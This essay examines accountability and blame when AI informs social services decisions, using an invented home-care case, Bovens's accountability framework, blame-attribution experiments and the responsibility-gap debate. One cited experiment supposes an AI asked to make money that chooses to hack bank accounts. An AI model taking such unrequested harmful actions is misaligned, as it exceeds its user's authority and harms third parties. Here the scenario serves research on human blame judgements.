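# Organisational accountability for AI used in social services decisions

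## AI in social services and the meaning of accountability

Social services are the part of government that pays benefits, arranges care for older and disabled people, and protects children from abuse and neglect. Officials make many individual decisions, such as whether a person qualifies for a payment, how many hours of help someone gets at home, and whether to send an investigator to a family. Many public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) at some stage of these decisions. The systems range from statistical models that compute a score from a few hundred facts to language models that write prose. An AI-informed decision is one in which a system's score, classification or text influences or determines the outcome, whether or not a person signs it. Usually a person does sign, and the letter announcing the decision goes out in the agency's name.

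Officials made wrong decisions before they had software, but with software a single mistake can affect many more people. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, recounts the case of MiDAS, a Michigan system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, which produced false accusations against tens of thousands of people.

### Four ways AI enters a decision

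In child protection, AI usually takes the form of a risk score. Developers fit a model to old administrative records, the model turns a new report of abuse into a number, and the caseworker, the front-line official who handles the case, sees that number beside the file. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied teams in Douglas County, Colorado, who saw a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would go into care outside the home within two years. That chance was 35 percent at a score of 20 and under 5 percent at scores below 9. The county developed the tool with a research centre at a New Zealand university. The centre is therefore the supplier, meaning the outside company or institute that builds or maintains a system. Supervisors may get a score too. Los Angeles County has used one since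 August 2021 to help supervisors oversee the highest-risk investigations, according to LA County DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026).

A classification goes further because it sets the level of service. In Australian home care, an assessor records an older person's needs, an algorithm uses this record to determine a funding level, and an official called an assessment delegate issues the decision (Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026).

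Other models select existing claims for an official to review and do not set the amount paid. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing one in November 2026 on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Such a review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not an accusation. A month earlier, the department told a member of parliament that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

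Language models have entered social services as tools for paperwork. A social worker records a conversation, and software transcribes it and drafts the case note or the formal assessment that the law requires. Colleagues who never met the family may later rely on that text, so the tool can influence decisions even though it produces no score. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied such tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The institute's Imogen Parker (2026) warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* of serious consequences where nobody reviews the drafts properly.

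### One assessment, from interview to letter

An invented case, loosely based on how Australia divides the work, shows who does what. Ruth Keane is 81, lives alone and has Parkinson's disease. She moves well for a few hours after her morning tablets, but at night she can barely get to the bathroom. She applies for home care from the agency, the public body in whose name the decision will be issued. An agency caseworker visits at 10.30 am and stays for an hour, within the 45 to 90 minutes that Eastern Health, an Australian health service, tells clients to expect. The caseworker watches Keane cross the kitchen without a stick and ticks "walks independently indoors". Keane mentions that she has fallen twice at night, and the caseworker types this into the notes box.

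The algorithm turns the ticked answers into level 3 out of 8, which means six hours of help a week. It does not use the notes box. The caseworker thinks level 3 is too low, but agency rules forbid staff to change a level. A supervisor with forty files to clear approves the level the next morning without opening the notes. Ten days later Keane gets a letter with her level, her hours and the date by which she can ask for a review. The letter does not mention an algorithm. Five weeks later she falls at two in the morning and breaks her hip.

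Only two officials handled her file. The result owes something to at least six parties.

| Who | Part in Keane's result | Who can question them |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Recorded how Keane moved on a good morning | Supervisor; professional regulator |
| Supervisor | Approved the level without opening the notes | Programme head |
| Programme head | Chose a questionnaire with no item on change over the day; had the supplier's test report | Agency head; internal auditors |
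| Agency head | Took office the week before the letter; a predecessor bought the tool | Minister; ombudsman; courts |
| Minister | Set the budget, and so the hours that each level buys | Parliament; voters |
| Supplier | Built the algorithm from past daytime assessments; reported that it placed people with changeable conditions too low | The agency, under the contract; courts |

The most damaging choice in the table is arguably the questionnaire, which the programme head chose two years before the visit, without knowing that Ruth Keane existed. This is typical of automated administration. Dedyaev takes the point from earlier work by the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who argue that once software contains a rule, discretion moves from front-line officials towards the people who design the system. A caseworker applying the rule by hand could have made an exception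 for Keane without changing it for anyone else, but making an exception to a coded rule requires somebody to redesign the system.

### Who answers, to whom and about what

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum is whoever has the standing to demand this: a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor, or sometimes a journalist. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning can be checked and is narrower than the one in political talk, where "accountability" is often little more than a word of praise.

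Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He does not require an actual penalty, and he counts informal consequences, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. He also avoids the word "sanction", partly so that the definition covers ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries they cannot formally punish anybody, but they can be very effective at securing redress.

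Suppose that an ombudsman takes up Keane's complaint. The agency head then has to answer to the ombudsman for her agency's use of a tool that took no account of needs at night. The ombudsman can publish a critical finding, and parliament can then press the minister, who can press her. This example has all the elements of accountability. If the agency had only posted the tool's error rates on its website, it would have been transparent. Bovens treats transparency as a help to accountability rather than a form of it, since no particular forum need examine the figures. Control also differs from accountability, because an order never to alter a level directs the caseworker's conduct very effectively without requiring anybody to justify anything.

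Officials give an account after the event, but the obligation to give it can exist long before, and officials who expect questions may act differently. If the programme head had known that he would have to explain the questionnaire to an auditor, he might have read the supplier's report more carefully. This is the main practical reason for establishing the obligation in advance, and it is also why the definition has to describe an arrangement rather than a character trait. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people admire in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, in which a forum can hold an actor to account. Keane's caseworker may have plenty of the virtue, but an agency can write only the mechanism into its rules.

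The hardest part to fill in is usually the actor. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider struggles to work out who did what, a difficulty that political theorists call the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can deal with it:

- It can treat the organisation itself as the actor, and so avoid having to trace individuals. Courts often do this.
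- It can start at the top. The minister or director takes the blame in public and then questions subordinates in private.
- It can pick any member to answer for the whole body, which Bovens thinks appropriate only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet.
- It can judge each official by his or her actual contribution.

Bovens considers judging people by their actual contribution far more adequate morally than judging them by rank or membership, which may make a person suffer out of all proportion to what he or she did. An agency that wants to settle accountability in advance can decide that its head will answer for the home-care tool, but it cannot determine how much each official will contribute to a harm that has not happened yet. Any advance arrangement will therefore rest largely on position, and will be open to the complaint that position is a poor guide to fault.

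### Blame, cause, moral responsibility and liability

Keane's daughter blames the caseworker, who ticked the box and is the only person from the agency the family has met. Blame is the judgement that someone is at fault for a harm. Anyone can make that judgement, on any evidence, without first following a procedure.

Causal contribution is a question of fact. The tick contributed to the result, since a different answer would have produced a higher level. The questionnaire, the supervisor's haste and Keane's morning tablets also contributed, though nobody would blame the tablets. The new agency head contributed almost nothing, but she is the one who must explain the decision to the ombudsman, so a person can be accountable for a result she did not cause.

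On most accounts, moral responsibility depends not only on what people caused but also on what they knew and could have done. By that test, the programme head is the most responsible, because he had the supplier's report and could have added a question about nights. The caseworker's responsibility is harder to judge. She saw that the level was too low and had no power to change it, though she could perhaps have telephoned. Some philosophers argue that AI produces harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody had enough knowledge or control. This is called a responsibility gap.

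Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject the idea that such gaps simply come with the technology. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials give up part of their own judgement and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. Keane's caseworker did comply. For this arrangement to be legitimate, someone further up must answer for the decision, through a chain of people that ends with elected representatives. When responsibility is lost, Schmitz and Bryson attribute the loss to choices people made in designing the institution and the system. That seems right about Keane's case, where several such choices explain the gap, but it does not show that every case would be the same.

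Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without personal fault. Depending on the jurisdiction, a court might order the agency to pay Keane even if all its officials had behaved reasonably. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept that organisations can be liable, usually including public bodies, though most European states exempt public bodies from criminal liability. The programme head might personally owe Keane nothing, even though he is morally responsible. Front-line staff cannot count on the same protection. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for mistakes in case notes drafted by AI.

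### Where blame and the duty to answer part

An agency has little control over whom people blame. People assign blame intuitively, and in experiments their judgments shift with details such as who built the tool. No regulation can determine whom Keane's daughter will be angry with. But the agency can define the duty to answer before the first assessment takes place, by writing down who will explain a wrong level, to which forum, and what may happen to that person if the explanation is bad.

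A person or organisation can be blamed without having this formal duty, or have the duty without being blamed. Blame may fall on someone who had little control over the system, as it does on Keane's caseworker, a position known as the moral crumple zone. Real assessors in Australia may be in the same position. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports an independent MP's complaint that the health department was blaming assessors for results it had forbidden them to correct.

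The opposite case, in which the person with a formal duty to answer is someone nobody thinks of blaming, draws less attention. An agency head one week into the job can apologise without damaging her own reputation. Her apology meets the formal duty, but the programme head who had the report goes unnoticed and the questionnaire stays as it was. Naming a person in advance establishes who must speak when a decision goes wrong, but not whether that person had the power to prevent the harm or whether anything will change afterwards.

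## Whom people blame when an AI-informed decision goes wrong

Ruth Keane's daughter blamed the only official she had met. Researchers who study whom people generally blame mostly use vignettes, short invented stories about a decision that goes wrong. They change a detail between groups of readers, such as whether an agency built its algorithm or bought it, and ask everyone to rate how responsible each party is. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the changed detail is the most likely reason for any clear difference between the groups.

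Two opposite worries motivated most of these experiments. Some scholars fear that officials will use AI to escape blame, because the public will fault the algorithm instead of the person who used it. Others fear that front-line staff will become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures of a system they had little control over. Experimenters have found both patterns, under different conditions, but the studies closest to social services give officials little reason to expect that AI will shield them from blame.

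### Public agencies and judges

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 participants in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. They assigned more responsibility to the organisation when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had.

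Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. An agency that expects less blame for a bought tool has a reason to buy one, even if building its own would serve claimants better. The participants have a point, since an agency that builds a tool gets more chances to notice its faults. But an agency can also know about the faults of a tool it buys. Keane's programme head had the supplier's test report, and her level would have been wrong whoever had written the code. People who assign blame according to who built the tool may be too lenient with an agency that knowingly bought a bad one.

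People may also want a particular party to explain a decision, whoever was at fault. In an experiment in China, 978 adults imagined they were about to receive a welfare payment. A company's AI system would calculate the amount, and staff at the city's social security bureau would confirm it. The researchers varied what Bovens calls the actor, who would have to account for the decision (the AI system, the company's developers or the bureau's staff), and the forum, which would hold the actor to account (political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens). Each participant rated three of the nine combinations for fairness, trust and acceptability.

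Participants liked the arrangement best when the bureau's staff had to answer and citizens asked the questions. They liked it least when the AI system had to answer for itself. On a seven-point scale, trust was about 0.3 points higher for staff than for developers, and about 0.2 points higher for citizens than for experts, whom participants may have seen as too close to the government. These differences are small, perhaps because nothing goes wrong in the story, and they concern the duty to answer rather than blame. Keane's caseworker could explain why she ticked the box, but not why the questionnaire has no item about nights. People who want to hear from front-line staff may therefore get a sincere account from someone who does not know the reason.

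The fullest test of whether an individual official can avoid blame by following an algorithm concerns judges. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy presented versions of one story to three samples of the American public, about 4,200 people in total. A judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both first recommend probation or prison. Legal scholars had predicted that a judge who followed the algorithm would get less blame and that one who went against it would get more.

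In the first two samples, participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale. They blamed a judge who defied it more by 6 percent of the scale. The difference between following and defying was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the probation officer. In the third sample, neither increase in blame was statistically significant. Participants blamed an algorithm that had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

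Ozer and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. In the third sample, participants often felt that a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who felt this way blamed the judge more. Some commented that judges "hold the office". When a judge defied the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 percent more than those with the least. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has to guess how much the people judging the decision trust experts.

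A caseworker's position differs from a judge's in two ways. First, agency rules forbade Keane's caseworker to change the level, so it would be hard to accuse her of giving up a judgement she was never allowed to make. Second, the judge's mistake was leniency. Ozer and colleagues could not test the opposite mistake, because nobody can know whether a person in prison would have offended if free. In benefits and home care, an agency can go wrong by refusing help to someone who needs it, and that person can complain.

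### Sharing the work with an AI

Most of the other experiments are set in banking, law and war, but they vary factors that also matter in social services, such as how much the AI decides and who else is involved. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, that varied only whether a bank employee processed loans with an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found the team at fault without showing which partner had caused the error. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two.

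In all six comparisons, the human got a larger share of the blame when paired with an AI than with a colleague, by 7 to 14 points. When the team had falsified clients' finances, the employee's share was about 51 with a colleague and about 65 with an AI. The shift was nearly the same for a trivial filing error. It was also nearly the same when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually try to avoid blaming themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute part of the effect to participants seeing the AI as less free to choose, and therefore seeing the human as the one who could have acted differently.

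This resembles the moral crumple zone, but the study design probably exaggerates the effect. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the human and the software, so assigning less to one meant assigning more to the other. Anyone who found it absurd to hold software responsible had to move the slider towards the human, even if they didn't think the human had done anything worse. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their studies.

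In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts to do it. Fifty participants gave the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. A second experiment varied how much the AI decided. When the user ordered the hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the AI got 74 and the user 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well hardly changed these ratings, so blame apparently depended on who chose the harmful method.

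A third experiment reversed the roles. A human who hacked on an AI's explicit orders was rated about 87 for blame, compared with the earlier 47 for an AI that hacked on a human's orders. People seem to accept obedience as a partial excuse for software but not for a person, who could have refused. This is discouraging for officials who go along with a system's output, although an official bound by strict agency rules is much less free to refuse than someone told by a chatbot to rob a bank.

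Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants now blamed the user less, particularly when the user had asked only for money, while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same. The last experiment split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though participants could have given every party 100 and the user had behaved no better. Describing more of the parties behind a harm can apparently make one of them look less guilty, and Keane's case involves at least six parties.

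*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) varied the roles of both the AI and the human reviewer. Its 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating facts. In one version, the AI only found and organised documents, and the reviewer judged the case. In another, the AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and revise. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors before confirming the result. Across the three versions, the reviewer's perceived responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

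Keane's supervisor worked much like the reviewer in the last version, but had the notes and could have opened them. Reviewers who do less attract less blame. An agency might find this comforting, but it should probably worry, because participants evidently did not believe that a human had taken charge just because a human confirmed the decision. Liu and Li point out that the experiment cannot separate the effects of what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how many chances there were to intervene, because they changed all three at once. Their surviving records also don't show why 18 of the 318 people they initially recruited are missing from the results.

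Blame can also move up a hierarchy. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a war crime in which a general sends out an aircraft and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants held an AI pilot less responsible than a human one, though the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. In all three countries, they held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. The average responsibility rating for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions.

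The average stayed steady, but in the AI version half of the responsibility went to a machine that cannot explain itself to a court or pay compensation. Participants gave the general some of the responsibility that a human pilot would have had, though they still held him less responsible than they held a human pilot. If people reason in the same way about public services, an agency head who replaces assessors' decisions with an algorithm's will be blamed more for errors than before, but some of the blame will go to the software.

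People tend to blame software more when they think it has a mind. In Joo (2024), *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 180 participants read stories that drew on real incidents, such as an AI system that put high-status people first in the queue for Covid-19 vaccines. On average, they assigned about 8 percent of the responsibility to the AI, 17 percent to the government, 35 percent to the company and 40 percent to the programmer. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company.

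Joo ran two further experiments that manipulated people's belief that the AI had a mind, because the correlation could not show whether that belief or the urge to blame came first. In some versions of one story, the AI had a name, a height, hobbies and a dog. Seeing a mind in the AI again made people more likely to blame it. An agency that gives its benefits chatbot a first name and a cheerful character may therefore deflect a little blame from itself, intentionally or not.

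An AI system cannot be a defendant, so in court any blame that people put on it has to shift to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives that blame. They had 199 Americans act as jurors, each in two of four invented private lawsuits, including one over lost business data and one over a harmful weight-loss plan. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again.

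Three jurors who started with the same split of blame reassigned the AI's share in different ways. Each had given 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved all 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and lowered the company's to 30.

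Whether the middle juror shifted blame unfairly depends on the standard used. Of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, 73 percent passed some of its fault to the victim or the user when measured against a rule that the company should take the AI's whole share, compared with 27 percent when measured against proportional scaling. In social services, the victim would be the claimant and the user the caseworker. If the pattern carries over, a complaints procedure that recognises only human fault could shift some of the algorithm's blame onto Keane for not insisting on how bad her nights were.

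The table shows who gained and who lost blame in each experiment. It leaves out the Chinese welfare experiment, which did not measure blame.

| Experiment | What changed | Who gained blame | Who lost blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | An algorithm discriminated instead of a human | No clear shift | The agency did not |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | The agency built the algorithm instead of an outside developer | Agency | Not applicable |
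| Ozer and colleagues | The judge followed an algorithm instead of deciding alone | Judge, slightly, in two of three samples | Nobody |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The employee's partner was an AI instead of a colleague | Employee | Partner |
| Carro and Lagnado | The AI chose the harmful means instead of the user | AI | User |
| Carro and Lagnado | The story included a careless developer | Developer | User, but not the AI |
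| Liu and Li | The AI did more of the work and the reviewer less | AI | Reviewer |
| Kneer and Christen | The pilot was an AI instead of a human | General | Pilot |
| Joo | Participants saw more of a mind in the AI | AI | Company (a correlation) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The AI could no longer bear fault | Company, user or victim | AI |

### Why the results conflict

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people blame a human more when the human's partner is an AI, while Liu and Li found that people blame the human less when the AI takes a more active role. Both findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues kept the bank employee's job the same and changed only the partner, whereas Liu and Li gave the legal reviewer an AI in every version but less and less to do. Keane's caseworker could easily get more blame than if a colleague had worked out the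 level by hand, but less than if she had set the level herself with an AI to look things up. A manager who has heard only one of these findings could draw the wrong lesson from it.

Some of the conflict between findings comes from how studies ask participants to assign blame. When shares must add up to 100, blaming one party more means blaming another less. With separate scales, participants can blame everyone, and Ozer and colleagues found roughly this pattern: participants blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. The number of parties matters too. The AI got about 8 percent of the blame in Joo's study, where the list also included a programmer, a company and a government, but about 35 percent in the falsified-loans story, where the only alternative was one employee.

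When people must choose from a list of answers, the results also can't show whether they would have blamed someone who isn't on it. If a survey about Keane's case offered only the caseworker, the algorithm and the agency, it could not show that people blamed the programme head. The general in the war story is perhaps the closest equivalent to a senior official who put a system into use, but even he sent the pilot on a particular mission rather than choosing a faulty questionnaire two years earlier.

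The wording of the questions probably also explains some of the difference between studies. Nguyen and colleagues asked about "legally relevant fault" after training their jurors to consider care, causation and foreseeability, and most of those jurors assigned the AI none. Kneer and Christen asked about moral responsibility and got ratings for the AI above the midpoint. The two studies used very different stories, so wording cannot explain the whole contrast. Liu and Li averaged questions about blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors into a single score, so a fall in that score could reflect a change in any of them.

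Blame also depends on whether people know who made the mistake. Participants in the loan experiments never learned which partner had erred, and they tended to blame the human. Those in the hacking experiments knew who had chosen to break the law, and they mostly blamed that party, whether human or AI. A family that receives a baffling letter knows about as little as the participants in the loan experiments, but it may know much more once an ombudsman has reported. Blame could therefore shift during a case from the caseworker to whoever turns out to have made the decisive choice.

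Studies of blame can disagree even within one field. Nguyen and colleagues cite a driving study by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes. They also cite a study by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers. Findings about cars or banks therefore can't be assumed to apply unchanged to child protection.

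### From a vignette to a real claimant

Vignettes are good at showing that a detail can change people's judgement, but they are much weaker evidence of how much blame a real caseworker or agency will face. The biggest difference from real cases is probably that participants learn within a few sentences that an AI took part and that the outcome was bad, whereas Keane's letter did not mention an algorithm. A family that does not know about a tool cannot blame the tool, its supplier or the official who bought it, so real claimants may well blame front-line staff more often than participants do.

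Participants also have nothing at stake. Many belong to online panels and read the story for a small payment. They have not dealt with the caseworker or waited months for a reply. Their views on blame may not lead to action either. In the first two American samples, the judge's use of advice slightly changed how much blame participants assigned, but did not affect whether they would vote for the judge. The mock jurors were deciding over imaginary money, but their verdicts were fairly stable. After the researchers explained legal rules under which a small change in fault could decide who paid, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold.

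Officials are even harder to represent in these experiments, which at most ask members of the public to imagine that they work in a bank. Real officials have careers and professional regulators to think about, and they act on what they expect others to blame them for, though those expectations can be wrong. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame if a defendant reoffends after the algorithm recommended leniency. If so, they are counting on a reduction in blame that the American participants did not give them.

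The Dutch experiment is the best guide for a public agency because it was about public services and had a large sample. However, it concerned discrimination, which people may judge more harshly than a miscalculated number of care hours. The agreement among Americans, Japanese and Germans about the general gives some reason to generalise, but all three countries are rich democracies, and a war crime is very different from a benefits decision.

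Whether AI really creates responsibility gaps is a philosophical question that opinion surveys cannot settle. But the idea of a single gap poorly describes how people react, since participants nearly always found someone to blame. Whom they blamed depended on who had selected the harmful means, how much work the human had left to do, who had built the tool and which parties the researchers let them name. The closest thing to a gap in their intuitions is the share of blame they gave to the software, because software cannot be held accountable for it.

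## Whether responsibility can fairly be assigned in advance

People who read about an AI error nearly always blame somebody, but that person may not deserve it. Some philosophers think that nobody deserves blame for the errors of certain AI systems. If they are right, it would be unfair for an agency to blame an official for its home-care tool's errors, even if it had named that official in advance.

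### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that someone who uses an ordinary machine as instructed accepts responsibility for what it normally does. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this division of responsibility. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings.

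Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots*. His example, which Kneer and Christen later adapted for their experiment, is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they cannot control what it will choose. The officer who sent it did not pick the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires suffering and the machine cannot suffer.

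The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and enough knowledge of the relevant facts.
2. Some AI systems leave everyone involved, from designer to user, without that control or knowledge.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the system itself.
4. Therefore, for some harms, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

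Sparrow recognises that an army could hold the officer responsible, but he thinks this would be unfair to the officer. He also thinks that holding nobody responsible would be unfair to the dead, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Requiring a human signature would not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot who fires because an AI system has labelled an aircraft as hostile is relying on a judgement he did not make, much as Keane's supervisor relied on the home-care tool.

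### Testing the premises on a care-needs tool

Blame almost certainly requires some control and knowledge. But Matthias notes that holding a person responsible can mean expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or subjecting her to reactions such as resentment and censure. Control matters much more for censure than for explanation. Keane's caseworker could not change the level, but she can still say what she saw and why she ticked the box.

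The claim that nobody had control or knowledge is much weaker in Keane's case. Matthias himself distinguishes systems that store their rules as explicit statements, which people can read and correct, from neural networks, which store what they have learned as numerical weights. People have to infer a neural network's behaviour by feeding it test cases, and if it keeps learning in use, even testing cannot fully settle how it will behave. Keane's tool always gives the same level for the same ticks, and the programme head had the supplier's report on its weakness.

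If the agency replaced this tool with a model that retrained itself every month on new assessments, nobody could say in advance what level a particular person with Parkinson's would get. Officials would still know that some people would get the wrong level, and they could make a reasonable guess about who was most at risk. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because a low error rate does not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. That seems too quick, because an agency that cannot predict an individual error can still test the model on people whose needs vary over the day, set money aside for reviews, or decide not to use it.

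Matthias also considers machines that work too fast for anyone to supervise. But Keane's level waited overnight for approval, and her letter took ten days. The supervisor's difficulty was having forty files to clear, a staffing problem rather than a property of the algorithm.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can check whether a system is working correctly without understanding how it works inside, as long as people can read what goes into the bureaucracy and what comes out. This is roughly right for care levels, since a caseworker who has spent an hour at someone's home can often tell that six hours of care a week is too few. The argument is less convincing for predictions. In Douglas County, most children with even the highest risk score would not go into care, so a caseworker could not tell from one family's outcome whether the score had been wrong. An analyst with the records of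 thousands of families might be able to tell whether the scores were reliable. For risk scores, the knowledge a person needs before they can fairly be blamed is therefore mostly available to the people running the programme, and it would be unfair to expect it of the caseworker.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that people can sensibly blame software. They imagine a self-driving taxi that runs over a man lying in the road, because stopping would cause a delay and nobody is watching. A human driver who did this would show a lack of good will, and they argue that the taxi does too, so disapproval of it is fitting. But they say that being blameworthy in this sense does not imply deserving punishment or owing anyone an explanation. Keane needs an explanation, so the argument would not help her even if it is right. Schmitz and Bryson give a practical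 reason for holding only humans to account: penalties influence officials because they care about their rank, money and liberty, whereas an operator can delete a system's memory or change what it responds to.

### Negligence and the absence of a special gap

Many supposed responsibility gaps disappear once ordinary standards of care apply. Sebastian Köhler and colleagues argue that negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of them, according to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to find out what could go wrong. She cannot predict or control what it does next, but she is plainly to blame when it injures bystanders. Königs concludes that a gap could arise only where nobody had been careless or malicious, and he challenges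 those who believe in gaps to specify when that happens. He also doubts that such gaps would matter much, because careless people could still be blamed and punished, so everyone would still have a reason to take care. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them.

Keane's programme head is much like Königs's engineer, except that he had a written warning. However, Königs deliberately has a single engineer design, build and operate the vehicle, which leaves out the problem of many hands. Suppose the supplier had mentioned the tool's weakness only in a footnote, the programme head had read only the summary, and the caseworker had once raised a similar case with a manager who has since left. Each lapse would be small, and no one would clearly deserve the blame for a broken hip.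 Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would say that such a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, which an agency can at least ask before anyone gets hurt.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any special gap in responsibility, because people already assign responsibility in complicated situations and to unusual subjects. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, illustrate his view with pet owners, who are commonly responsible for damage that they could neither foresee nor directly control. The comparison supports Keane's claim against the agency, but it doesn't settle which official should count as the owner. A dog owner chose to have the dog and can usually keep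 it on a lead. Keane's caseworker was told to use a system that somebody else chose, and has no similar means of controlling it. Owners also often only have to pay for the damage, which doesn't require anyone to think badly of them.

Bleher and Braun, who study AI in hospitals, attribute gaps to mismanaged "diffusion", in which several people could be responsible and nobody has settled who is. In German hospitals, they note, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, and a patient can also sue the attending physician for malpractice. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Commanders would be responsible for what they control, such as the rules under which they send a weapon into combat. By this reasoning, the programme head should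 answer for Keane's questionnaire, and the caseworker only for recording her needs accurately.

### Answering without being at fault

A person can also owe an explanation without deserving blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry hits and kills a child although its driver has done nothing wrong. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused a type of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. The driver may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

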